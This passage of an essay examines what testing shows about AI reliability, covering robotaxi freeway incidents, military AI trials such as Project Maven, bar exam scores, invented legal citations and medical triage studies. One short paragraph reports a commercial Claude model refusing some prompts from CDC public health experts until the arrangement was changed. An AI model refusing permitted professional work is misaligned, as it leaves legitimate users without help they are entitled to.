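The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them, and its cities get little snow. Waymo writes that its record builds confidence that its process "will yield similar safety impact results as Waymo expands into new areas". The table supports that claim for more streets in warm cities, but much less for a different kind of road.

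### Construction closures on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to EVwire. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, describes Waymo cars later entering construction zones. On two days in April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where work was under way.

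Waymo found that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post by a rider who wrote that the car had "blasted through cones". The company stopped freeway driving on 19 May, recalled the software in all 3,871 freeway-capable cars, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it detected a possible one.

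On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists the five areas affected, out of 15 where Waymo runs driverless cars.

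Freeways differ from city streets in what a self-driving car encounters and in the consequences of its mistakes. Freeway crews lay out cones differently from one night to the next, and a car that misses a closure may reach workers on foot at high speed. A car that can't interpret a situation can usually stop on a city street without much danger, but stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous.

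The incidents also expose a weakness in the mileage formula, which assumes that each mile carries an independent risk. A fleet can drive a huge distance safely and then fail many times in one night. Five cars entered closures on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. Human drivers vary in the mistakes they make, but Waymo's cars share software, so a layout that confuses one may confuse every car that passes.

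None of this undermines Waymo's city record, and the company reported no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incident. Human drivers also stray into closed lanes, and without knowing how often, it is hard to say whether Waymo's cars do it more. The regulator's stronger evidence was that the problem had returned after a fix. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. In earlier disputes the company has cited its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, but that figure comes from surface streets and can't resolve a dispute about freeway driving.

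Waymo's cars have met other rare situations on ordinary roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Quartz (2026) reports another recall after a car with no passengers drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio in April 2026. Most errors like these would not show up in crash statistics, because nobody is in the car's way.

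### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat, and started removing the monitors in January 2026. The company had taken more than nine years to put cars on the road that did what the 2016 film had shown. In July it announced that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

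By the formula, that establishes little, even if "notable" includes every injury. At the human rate for Austin in Waymo's comparison, 380,000 miles would produce about 1.2 injury crashes, so an average human driver would have a 29 per cent chance of covering the distance without one. Tesla would need about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its injury crash rate is lower than the human rate. These figures are rough because the human rate is weighted towards the streets that Waymo uses.

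By the end of September the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles. Motorhead (2026), in the Tesla-critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 24 driverless crashes in that time: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. At least one person needed hospital treatment. Another 19 crashes happened with monitors on board, bringing the total since July 2025 to 43.

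According to the newsletter, crashes were rising faster than mileage. But if Tesla's July figure is right, most of the 2 million miles were driven in August and September, and the driverless cars crashed less often per mile in those months than before. The crash totals also can't be compared with Waymo's injury rate, because they include scrapes at walking pace.

Five of the crashes happened while a remote operator was driving, usually after the car had got stuck. In Dallas, an operator tried to steer a car out from between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and touched the SUV at 0.4 miles an hour. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, stresses that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that went well would not have produced a report. The five cases still show that Tesla's safety depends partly on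 remote operators. Waymo's remote staff give its cars information or advice, and Motorhead found no crash report from Waymo in which a remote operator was driving.

Tesla is expanding the conditions in which its robotaxis drive. Two months after its purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, began carrying the public, it had eight reported crashes, four of them in the driverless version (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). The Cybercab relies on cameras, without the laser sensors that most competitors use. Tesla initially stopped its driverless Cybercab service in Austin at 11 p.m., but now offers robotaxi rides at all hours in every city it serves. Its daytime miles are weak evidence of how well the cameras work after dark, and a crash total that combines day and night would not show a difference between the two.

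## What did military trials establish before AI was used in combat?

Waymo could count its crashes over 271 million miles because its cars meet similar traffic every day and hardly anyone tries to make them fail. Armed forces get few chances to rehearse a war, and in war the opponent deliberately changes a system's inputs. In DARPA's 1983 plan, for example, attackers defeated a radar by suddenly splitting up.

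An opponent also changes what an accuracy figure means. Suppose a program looks for vehicles in pictures taken in clear weather, in snow and under camouflage netting. Its overall accuracy is

A = Σ p(c) · a(c),

where a(c) is its accuracy in condition c and p(c) is the share of pictures taken in that condition. In civilian life, the weather and people's habits mostly settle those shares. In war the enemy can move when a(c) is lowest, or hide everything under netting, and so push A down towards the program's worst figure. The enemy may also invent a condition that nobody has tested. An average from a trial is therefore likely to be too high as a forecast of combat, even if the organisers measured it honestly.

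### AlphaDogfight

On 20 August 2020, DARPA staged five simulated dogfights between a program called Falco and an F-16 instructor with more than 2,000 flying hours, known only by his call sign, Banger. Falco won all five in about ten minutes. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that Heron Systems, a small American company, trained Falco by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards it gets. Over about five weeks, Falco fought billions of practice dogfights against 102 other programs.

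The simulator gave Falco exact information about where both aircraft were and what they were doing, which a real pilot has to estimate. Each fight was one against one, with guns only. The "gun" was a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long that did damage whenever it covered the target, so Falco never had to decide when to fire. In training, real pilots are not allowed to pass within 500 feet of each other or take certain head-on shots. The simulator did not enforce those rules, and both sides routinely broke them. Banger said his training had still made him uncomfortable with such shots, and that Falco exploited this.

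Some of the conditions favoured Banger. He sat in a chair, so he felt none of the forces of hard turns, and he could learn from one fight to the next, while the rules barred Falco from learning during the event. In the last fight, he took the combat down to the minimum permitted altitude. Earlier versions of Heron's agent had hit that limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but the company had since worked on the problem, and Falco stayed above it. This was a small test of how Falco coped with an opponent looking for a weakness.

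Falco's 5–0 win was good evidence that it could outfly a skilled human in that simulator. Tim Grayson of DARPA called dogfighting "a closed-world problem" and said machines were still a long way from managing a battle. His colleague Daniel Javorsek hoped to extend the approach to campaigns with many aircraft. The win was little evidence that this would work, since in a larger battle neither side knows where everyone is.

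### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA followed the win with flight tests rather than treating it as a reason to put Falco into service. In December 2022, developers loaded AI software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and flew it over Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the move from simulation to aircraft took less than three years.

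The team made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Some of those changes probably added abilities or swapped one program for another, so the total doesn't measure how inaccurate the simulator was. But it suggests that software good enough to win in a simulator still needed a lot of work before it could fight in an aircraft. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the programs "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights".

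The engineers tested the AI in the X-62A in stages, beginning with defensive manoeuvres against a human-flown F-16 and moving on to head-on passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off at any time, but they never had to intervene during the dogfights. Engineers could study the data from one flight, alter the software and fly again within hours.

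These flights tested part of the gap between simulation and combat, showing that software of this kind could control a real fighter close to another aircraft without the safety pilots stepping in. They did not reproduce the tactics of 2020, when both sides had often passed within 500 feet. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the stated purpose was to show that such programs could be tested safely. It also reports that officials declined to say how often the software beat the human pilot, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still won. The opponents were also colleagues flying a familiar type of aircraft, with no intent to kill.

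### A target recogniser that was confidently wrong

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Engineers then switched to a second sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

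An operator who trusted that confidence would expect ten errors in every hundred identifications and get about 75. IBM's Watson could withhold an answer on Jeopardy! when its confidence score was low, but that kind of filter works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. Here confidence stayed high, so a rule such as "ignore anything below 80 per cent" would probably have let most of the errors through.

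Simpson's figures are rounded numbers from a talk. The angle and the number of missiles changed at the same time, so nobody can tell from the figures which change reduced accuracy. Air Force Times later described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", which is an overstatement because the engineers had only changed sensors and no enemy was trying to hide the missiles.

Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on target recognition. Missy Cummings, a former naval aviator who studies AI, had described the same weakness in a 2020 report. Better data would help, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce, whereas developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians from more angles. Military developers therefore increasingly use artificial images, which may not resemble real ones.

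### Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, began with a demonstration. Marine colonel Drew Cukor wanted software that could search drone video for objects. A colleague of his paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy defense secretary, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

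The team met that date in Somalia, where special forces found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after a contractor helped them get some use from it, more than half of its detections were wrong. According to The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), the software labelled clouds as flying school buses and later, in Afghanistan, mistook trees for people.

Maven improved with use. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of an imminent drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found the man in less than a second. This example illustrates what the software could add, but one video can't show how many false alarms it would have raised on an ordinary day.

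The published accuracy figures are lower than that example suggests. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Manson found that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine, the software performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

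An enemy can also deliberately make targets harder to recognize. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets on his front because the Russians camouflage them. He thought it would work better against large, unhidden forces.

The American military still used Maven widely. On its busiest day in 2022, an army corps gave Ukraine 267 possible targets found with Maven's help. American forces later used Maven's target recognition to help choose air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and the Pentagon has since made Maven a permanent program for all the services.

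A program with these error rates can still be useful if people check what it finds, because rejecting a false alarm often takes less time than searching hours of video. The benefit depends on how much time the checkers have. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added language models and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds, although many people can work at once. She warns that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding, and one officer described approving the software's suggestions with "Accept. Accept. Accept." These newer figures measure speed and don't show whether Maven has become more accurate than it was in 2024.

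On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had picked the target. Preliminary findings pointed to outdated intelligence that still showed a military site, and former officials blamed the people who maintained the data. If they are right, better image recognition would not have prevented the strike, because somebody needed to check whether the record was current. A force that hits more than 1,000 targets in a day has less time for such checks.

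### Language models in military planning

Choosing how to attack a target is a different task from finding it, and early results were weaker. TweakTown's *US military uses AI to carry out air strikes*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the command responsible for the Middle East also tried algorithms that recommended weapons and plans of attack, but they fell short. In 2025 the Air Force tested AI software for planning battles. It produced more plans than people did, and faster, but Breaking Defense (2025) reports that some contained subtle errors. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example: the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. An expert can catch that kind of mistake, but may miss it when tired or hurried because the rest of the plan looks sensible.

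American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Two Pentagon approvals supported this use: a top-secret facility clearance for Anthropic, granted after 18 months of vetting, and a certification of Claude for use with sensitive data. Both approvals concern security and don't show whether the model gives good military advice.

The more relevant evidence came from trials of the model itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these trials in its account of the undisputed facts. Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations. The realistic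 prompts bring the source domain close to the target domain for jobs such as summarising intelligence. The results are a much weaker guide to how a model would perform if an enemy planted false reports for it to read.

The order also describes a small failure at a civilian agency, where safeguards that suited the general public hindered public health experts. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangement.

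### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, distinguished Claude's existing military uses from fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He wrote that Claude was already widely used for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, but that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence. He also said that Anthropic had offered to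 help make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's AI work, replied with two hypothetical examples in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*: a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, and a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep. He called intercepting the missile low-risk because it would happen in space. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for such cases, but he could not predict every use for the next 20 years. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call whenever it needed an exception, a claim the company called "patently false". Michael has also said that the Pentagon has no intention of using AI to fire weapons without human involvement, according to Defense Daily.

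Michael's examples are reassuring about the harm an error could do, since a shot that misses in space is unlikely to hit a civilian. They are less reassuring about opponents, because Michael suggested that AI might have to tell a missile from a decoy, and an enemy designs decoys to defeat that judgment. The Pentagon also can't rehearse against a real Chinese barrage. In these statements, Michael did not claim that Claude was reliable enough for the job. He and Amodei mainly disagreed about who should decide when it was.

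Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final terms, and in February and March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared the company a "supply chain risk". Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to the terms. In August the California court found that the action against Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Former security officials have asked that court to reconsider, arguing that a lawful process would have considered the specific risks of lethal autonomous weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

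One of the government's arguments bears on whether a language model can safely control a weapon, though the judges were not deciding that question. At a July hearing, the government's lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The lawyers meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it is at least as good a reason not to give any company's model control of a weapon based on its desk work.

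### What American rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires developers to check a weapon's hardware and software rigorously and to test it under realistic conditions, including against "adaptive adversaries" who use practical countermeasures. The weapon must stay within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further instructions from its operator. Developers must retest the weapon if they change it after operational testing. Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

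As written, this requirement accounts for opponents better than any of the trials described above did, but it has exceptions. Weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attack under an operator's supervision need no senior review, so Michael's laser might not need one either. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. And the review is for weapons that choose their own targets, whereas Maven proposes targets for a person to approve, though that difference matters less when the person approves one every few seconds.

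Carrying out the rules also takes staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, saying a review had found redundant work there. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he later listed test and evaluation among the barriers to AI that the department was "blowing up", and set up a team that can waive requirements not set by law. The directive is Pentagon policy rather than an act of Congress.

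International rules are further off. In July 2026, Kraus noted that more than a decade of United Nations efforts on autonomous weapons had produced no serious policy results, not even an agreed definition of "autonomy".

### The case for fielding early

Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the central claim of Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If China fields military AI first, American soldiers may die because their own side was still testing. Supporters of Maven add that delay has already led to deaths. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the team argued that they would have lived if the military had started using AI on its drone video sooner. Another told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The Pentagon's own accuracy figures,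 60 per cent for the machine and 84 per cent for humans, contradict this, at least for identifying objects.

A better argument is that some evidence can come only from using a system. Maven's developers learned about Ukrainian snow and wrecked tanks by working in Ukraine, and they reduced the number of algorithms from more than 1,500 to about two dozen for that war.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject the argument from urgency. They point out that American engineers set formal limits on acceptable risk during the nuclear arms race, when the pressure to hurry was at least as great. In their view, developers now substitute general benchmarks for tests of specific military uses. No aviation regulator would certify a "generic" vehicle, and a model's score on puzzles is no evidence that it can select targets. They also argue that haste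 can weaken a country's own defense, because commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack the systems that contain them.

The argument against relying on benchmarks is right, and Maven's results in the Philippines suggest that even a score from one battlefield may not hold on the next. The argument for excluding human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways, is less convincing. A commander without Maven still has to find targets, and tired analysts miss civilians such as shepherds. According to a National Academies report on testing Air Force AI, users are expected to judge a system against how well they did the job before they had it. That comparison should cover the kinds of error as well as the number, since an enemy who discovers that one copy of a program mistakes a decoy for a missile can exploit the same weakness in every copy.

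A military can also use software early without acting on its output, which is called shadow running. The navy tested its planning programs this way at Pearl Harbor in the 1980s, and Maven's developers could have learned about the problem with snow by the same method. Shadow running would not show how an enemy adapts once the software starts to affect the fighting. To learn that, a military needs people on its own side who are free to cheat, hide and deceive, and who get credit when the system fails.

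## What did exam scores show about legal and medical use of language models?

Khlaaf and Myers West objected that a general benchmark can't show whether a model is fit to select targets. Professional exams are the benchmarks the public knows best, and people already rely on them to decide who may practise law or medicine. But exams work for human candidates partly for reasons that don't apply to a model.

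Like driving examiners, legal and medical examiners can test a small part of what the work requires because human skills tend to occur together. A law graduate who writes a good essay on contracts has spent years reading real cases and knows that a case must exist before anyone can cite it, so bar examiners don't need to test that. New lawyers and doctors also normally work under experienced colleagues at first, and can lose their licences for serious misconduct. A model that passes has shown that it can answer exam questions, and probably that it knows much of the subject. Everything else that people infer from a human pass needs separate evidence.

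### GPT-4 and the bar exam

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put the score, 298 out of 400, in the top 10 per cent of test takers. Half the exam's marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for written work.

OpenAI did not explain how it calculated the percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the percentile roughly matched a chart from a February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and their scores are much lower. A typical February candidate scored about 264, compared with 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups of test-takers.

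| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | no figure | no figure |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th or 48th (Martínez gives both) | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. For a law firm comparing the model with its own staff, the most relevant row is the bottom one, where GPT-4's written work beat only about 15 per cent of successful candidates. The figures for first-time and successful candidates are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that those researchers rejected his conclusion.

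The advance was large on any of these measures, since the previous model had scored below the 10th percentile. But even an undisputed 90th-percentile score would have been weak evidence that the model could do legal work. As Martínez points out, the exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. Human candidates also sit the exam without books, while a model has been trained on so much text that it is effectively taking an open-book exam. These are problems of construct validity, and a better comparison group would not fix them.

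### Invented citations in court

In June 2023 a federal court in New York ruled in *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists ten pieces of fabricated case law in its entry for *Mata*. A case name, a court and a year are easy to imitate, so an invented citation can look exactly like a real one. The case exposed a failing that no bar exam score would have revealed, though it is not evidence that the bar exam result had misled anyone.

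The database had 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin had identified 1,398 by early May 2026. The legal technology vendor Vaquill reports 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

Charlotin's database mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the total misses fakes that nobody noticed. We also can't calculate an error rate from it, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without such errors. Part of the increase probably comes from wider use and from judges checking more often. Most entries from 2026 don't name the tool, so they show that the problem continues but not which models cause it.

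In early May 2026, people representing themselves accounted for 28 of the 50 most recent entries in Charlotin's list, and lawyers for 18. Someone with no legal training is less able to spot a fake and may have no colleague to ask. But professional supervision has failed too. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI.

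Courts have responded by holding the person who files the document responsible. They have fined lawyers, struck out briefs and ordered extra training. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Holding filers responsible restores some of the accountability that comes with a human lawyer's licence, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

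### Products built for lawyers

Legal publishers offered a remedy called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database of real cases and statutes, then gives the documents it finds to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said the method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

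Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that kind of claim with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly before running them so that they could not pick the ones that went badly. Eighty were general research questions, including 20 practice questions for the bar exam. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. Legal experts read each full answer and counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

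Between March and May 2024, Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 per cent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42 per cent accurately and hallucinated on 33 per cent. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent of the questions. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43 per cent, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

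Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, though the comparison was a little unfair to GPT-4. The researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have made it less likely to express uncertainty. They also chose many questions that were likely to produce errors, so ordinary legal work might produce fewer. But the products still hallucinated often on general research questions, which included the bar exam questions.

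Checking that a cited case exists would not catch some of the errors. Westlaw's product generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a United States Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Both cases were real, so a reader would have had to know the court system or open the Nebraska decision to find the mistake.

These rates are for the products as they were in spring 2024, and LLRX (2026) rightly advises caution about applying them to later versions. In late April 2026, however, Charlotin recorded sanctions against lawyers who had used LexisNexis products or CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, and filed documents containing invented cases. Those decisions show that lawyers using specialist products can still cite fake cases, but they don't show how often this happens.

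### From medical exams to consumer products

Medical exam scores have also risen. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a study of kidney specialists, notes that advanced models now match or exceed trained physicians on nephrology board exams. It adds that existing research relies heavily on multiple-choice questions, and that trials of whether models help doctors diagnose have had mixed results.

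Advising a patient at home is a different task from answering an exam question. An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, and somebody has already decided which ones matter, as with the written summaries given to MYCIN. A patient may not know which symptoms matter, and no doctor checks the advice before the patient acts on it.

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that gives health guidance directly to the public. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, reports that it went first to a small group of early users outside the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI had developed the feature alongside HealthBench, its own benchmark, which includes emergency cases.

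Another maker, Verily, published a pre-deployment study of its Personal Health Assistant in August 2026. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes testing a fixed version on simulated patients, with doctors reviewing the results. Fixing the version matters because a later update could behave differently. Simulated patients are closer to real use than exam questions, but designers still decide what the patients mention.

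### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai ran the first independent test of ChatGPT Health, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 60 short cases and made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. For each version, the product had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

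ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option than the doctors had in 33 of 64 responses (52 per cent) to clear emergencies. All 33 responses still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so Pye's article is wrong to describe them as failing to direct users "to seek medical attention". The 64 responses covered only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product made no such errors in another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and other textbook emergencies.

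In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of each case to six models from 2026: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The table gives the share of answers to emergency cases that were scored as not urgent enough.

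| Wording of the case | Model chooses a letter | Model answers in its own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Most of the difference came from how the models answered. When they answered in their own words, they often told the diabetic patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges and had to convert each answer to a letter. They usually scored this advice as C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In a separate asthma case, the effect was reversed. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers, but chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts.

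The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often patients would get dangerous advice. However, when the original asthma case gave only symptoms, the newer models still usually recommended less urgent care than the emergency department in every format. A doctor who checked some of the answers thought same-day care was appropriate, so even this may be a disagreement between doctors rather than a mistake by the models.

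Mount Sinai's findings on suicide depend on whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a crisis line, not on multiple-choice answers. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a man who had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 when the same message included normal laboratory results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the kind of model behind ChatGPT Health, not the product itself, so they could not check whether the banner had improved.

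A later comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, used questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates show that current products differ from one another, but they can't show whether models have improved since the Mount Sinai test, because the cases and scoring were different.

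### What gets lost in a conversation

A patient may leave out a symptom when describing a problem to the model, then misunderstand good advice or not follow it. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled research with real users that found problems at both stages. They conclude that tidy written cases are an easy test and that ordinary users would probably get worse results.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a conversation can also recover missing information. In their study, 37 per cent of free-text answers included at least one question for the patient, and 60 per cent made the advice depend on information the model had not been given. The test ended before the patient could reply. They propose tests with several turns and patient replies written in advance, which would show whether a model's questions obtain the fact it needs and whether its advice then uses that fact.

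Information from earlier conversations matters too. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. These took place between December 2022 and February 2026, with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge, rated between 21 and 26 per cent of the conversations in each country as high-risk.

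The researchers then gave the judge a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier chats, and the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had looked safe now looked unsafe for that user. For example, advice to fast may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer.

These are ratings by a language model, not records of harm, and no clinician checked them. Each conversation was given the score of its worst message, so longer conversations had more chances to count as high-risk. Risk rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, but the rise is hard to interpret because people may also have begun to have longer or more serious conversations. GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor in India and Nigeria. The study does not compare these results with what users would have done without ChatGPT, which matters where doctors are scarce.

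### Trials in which models helped

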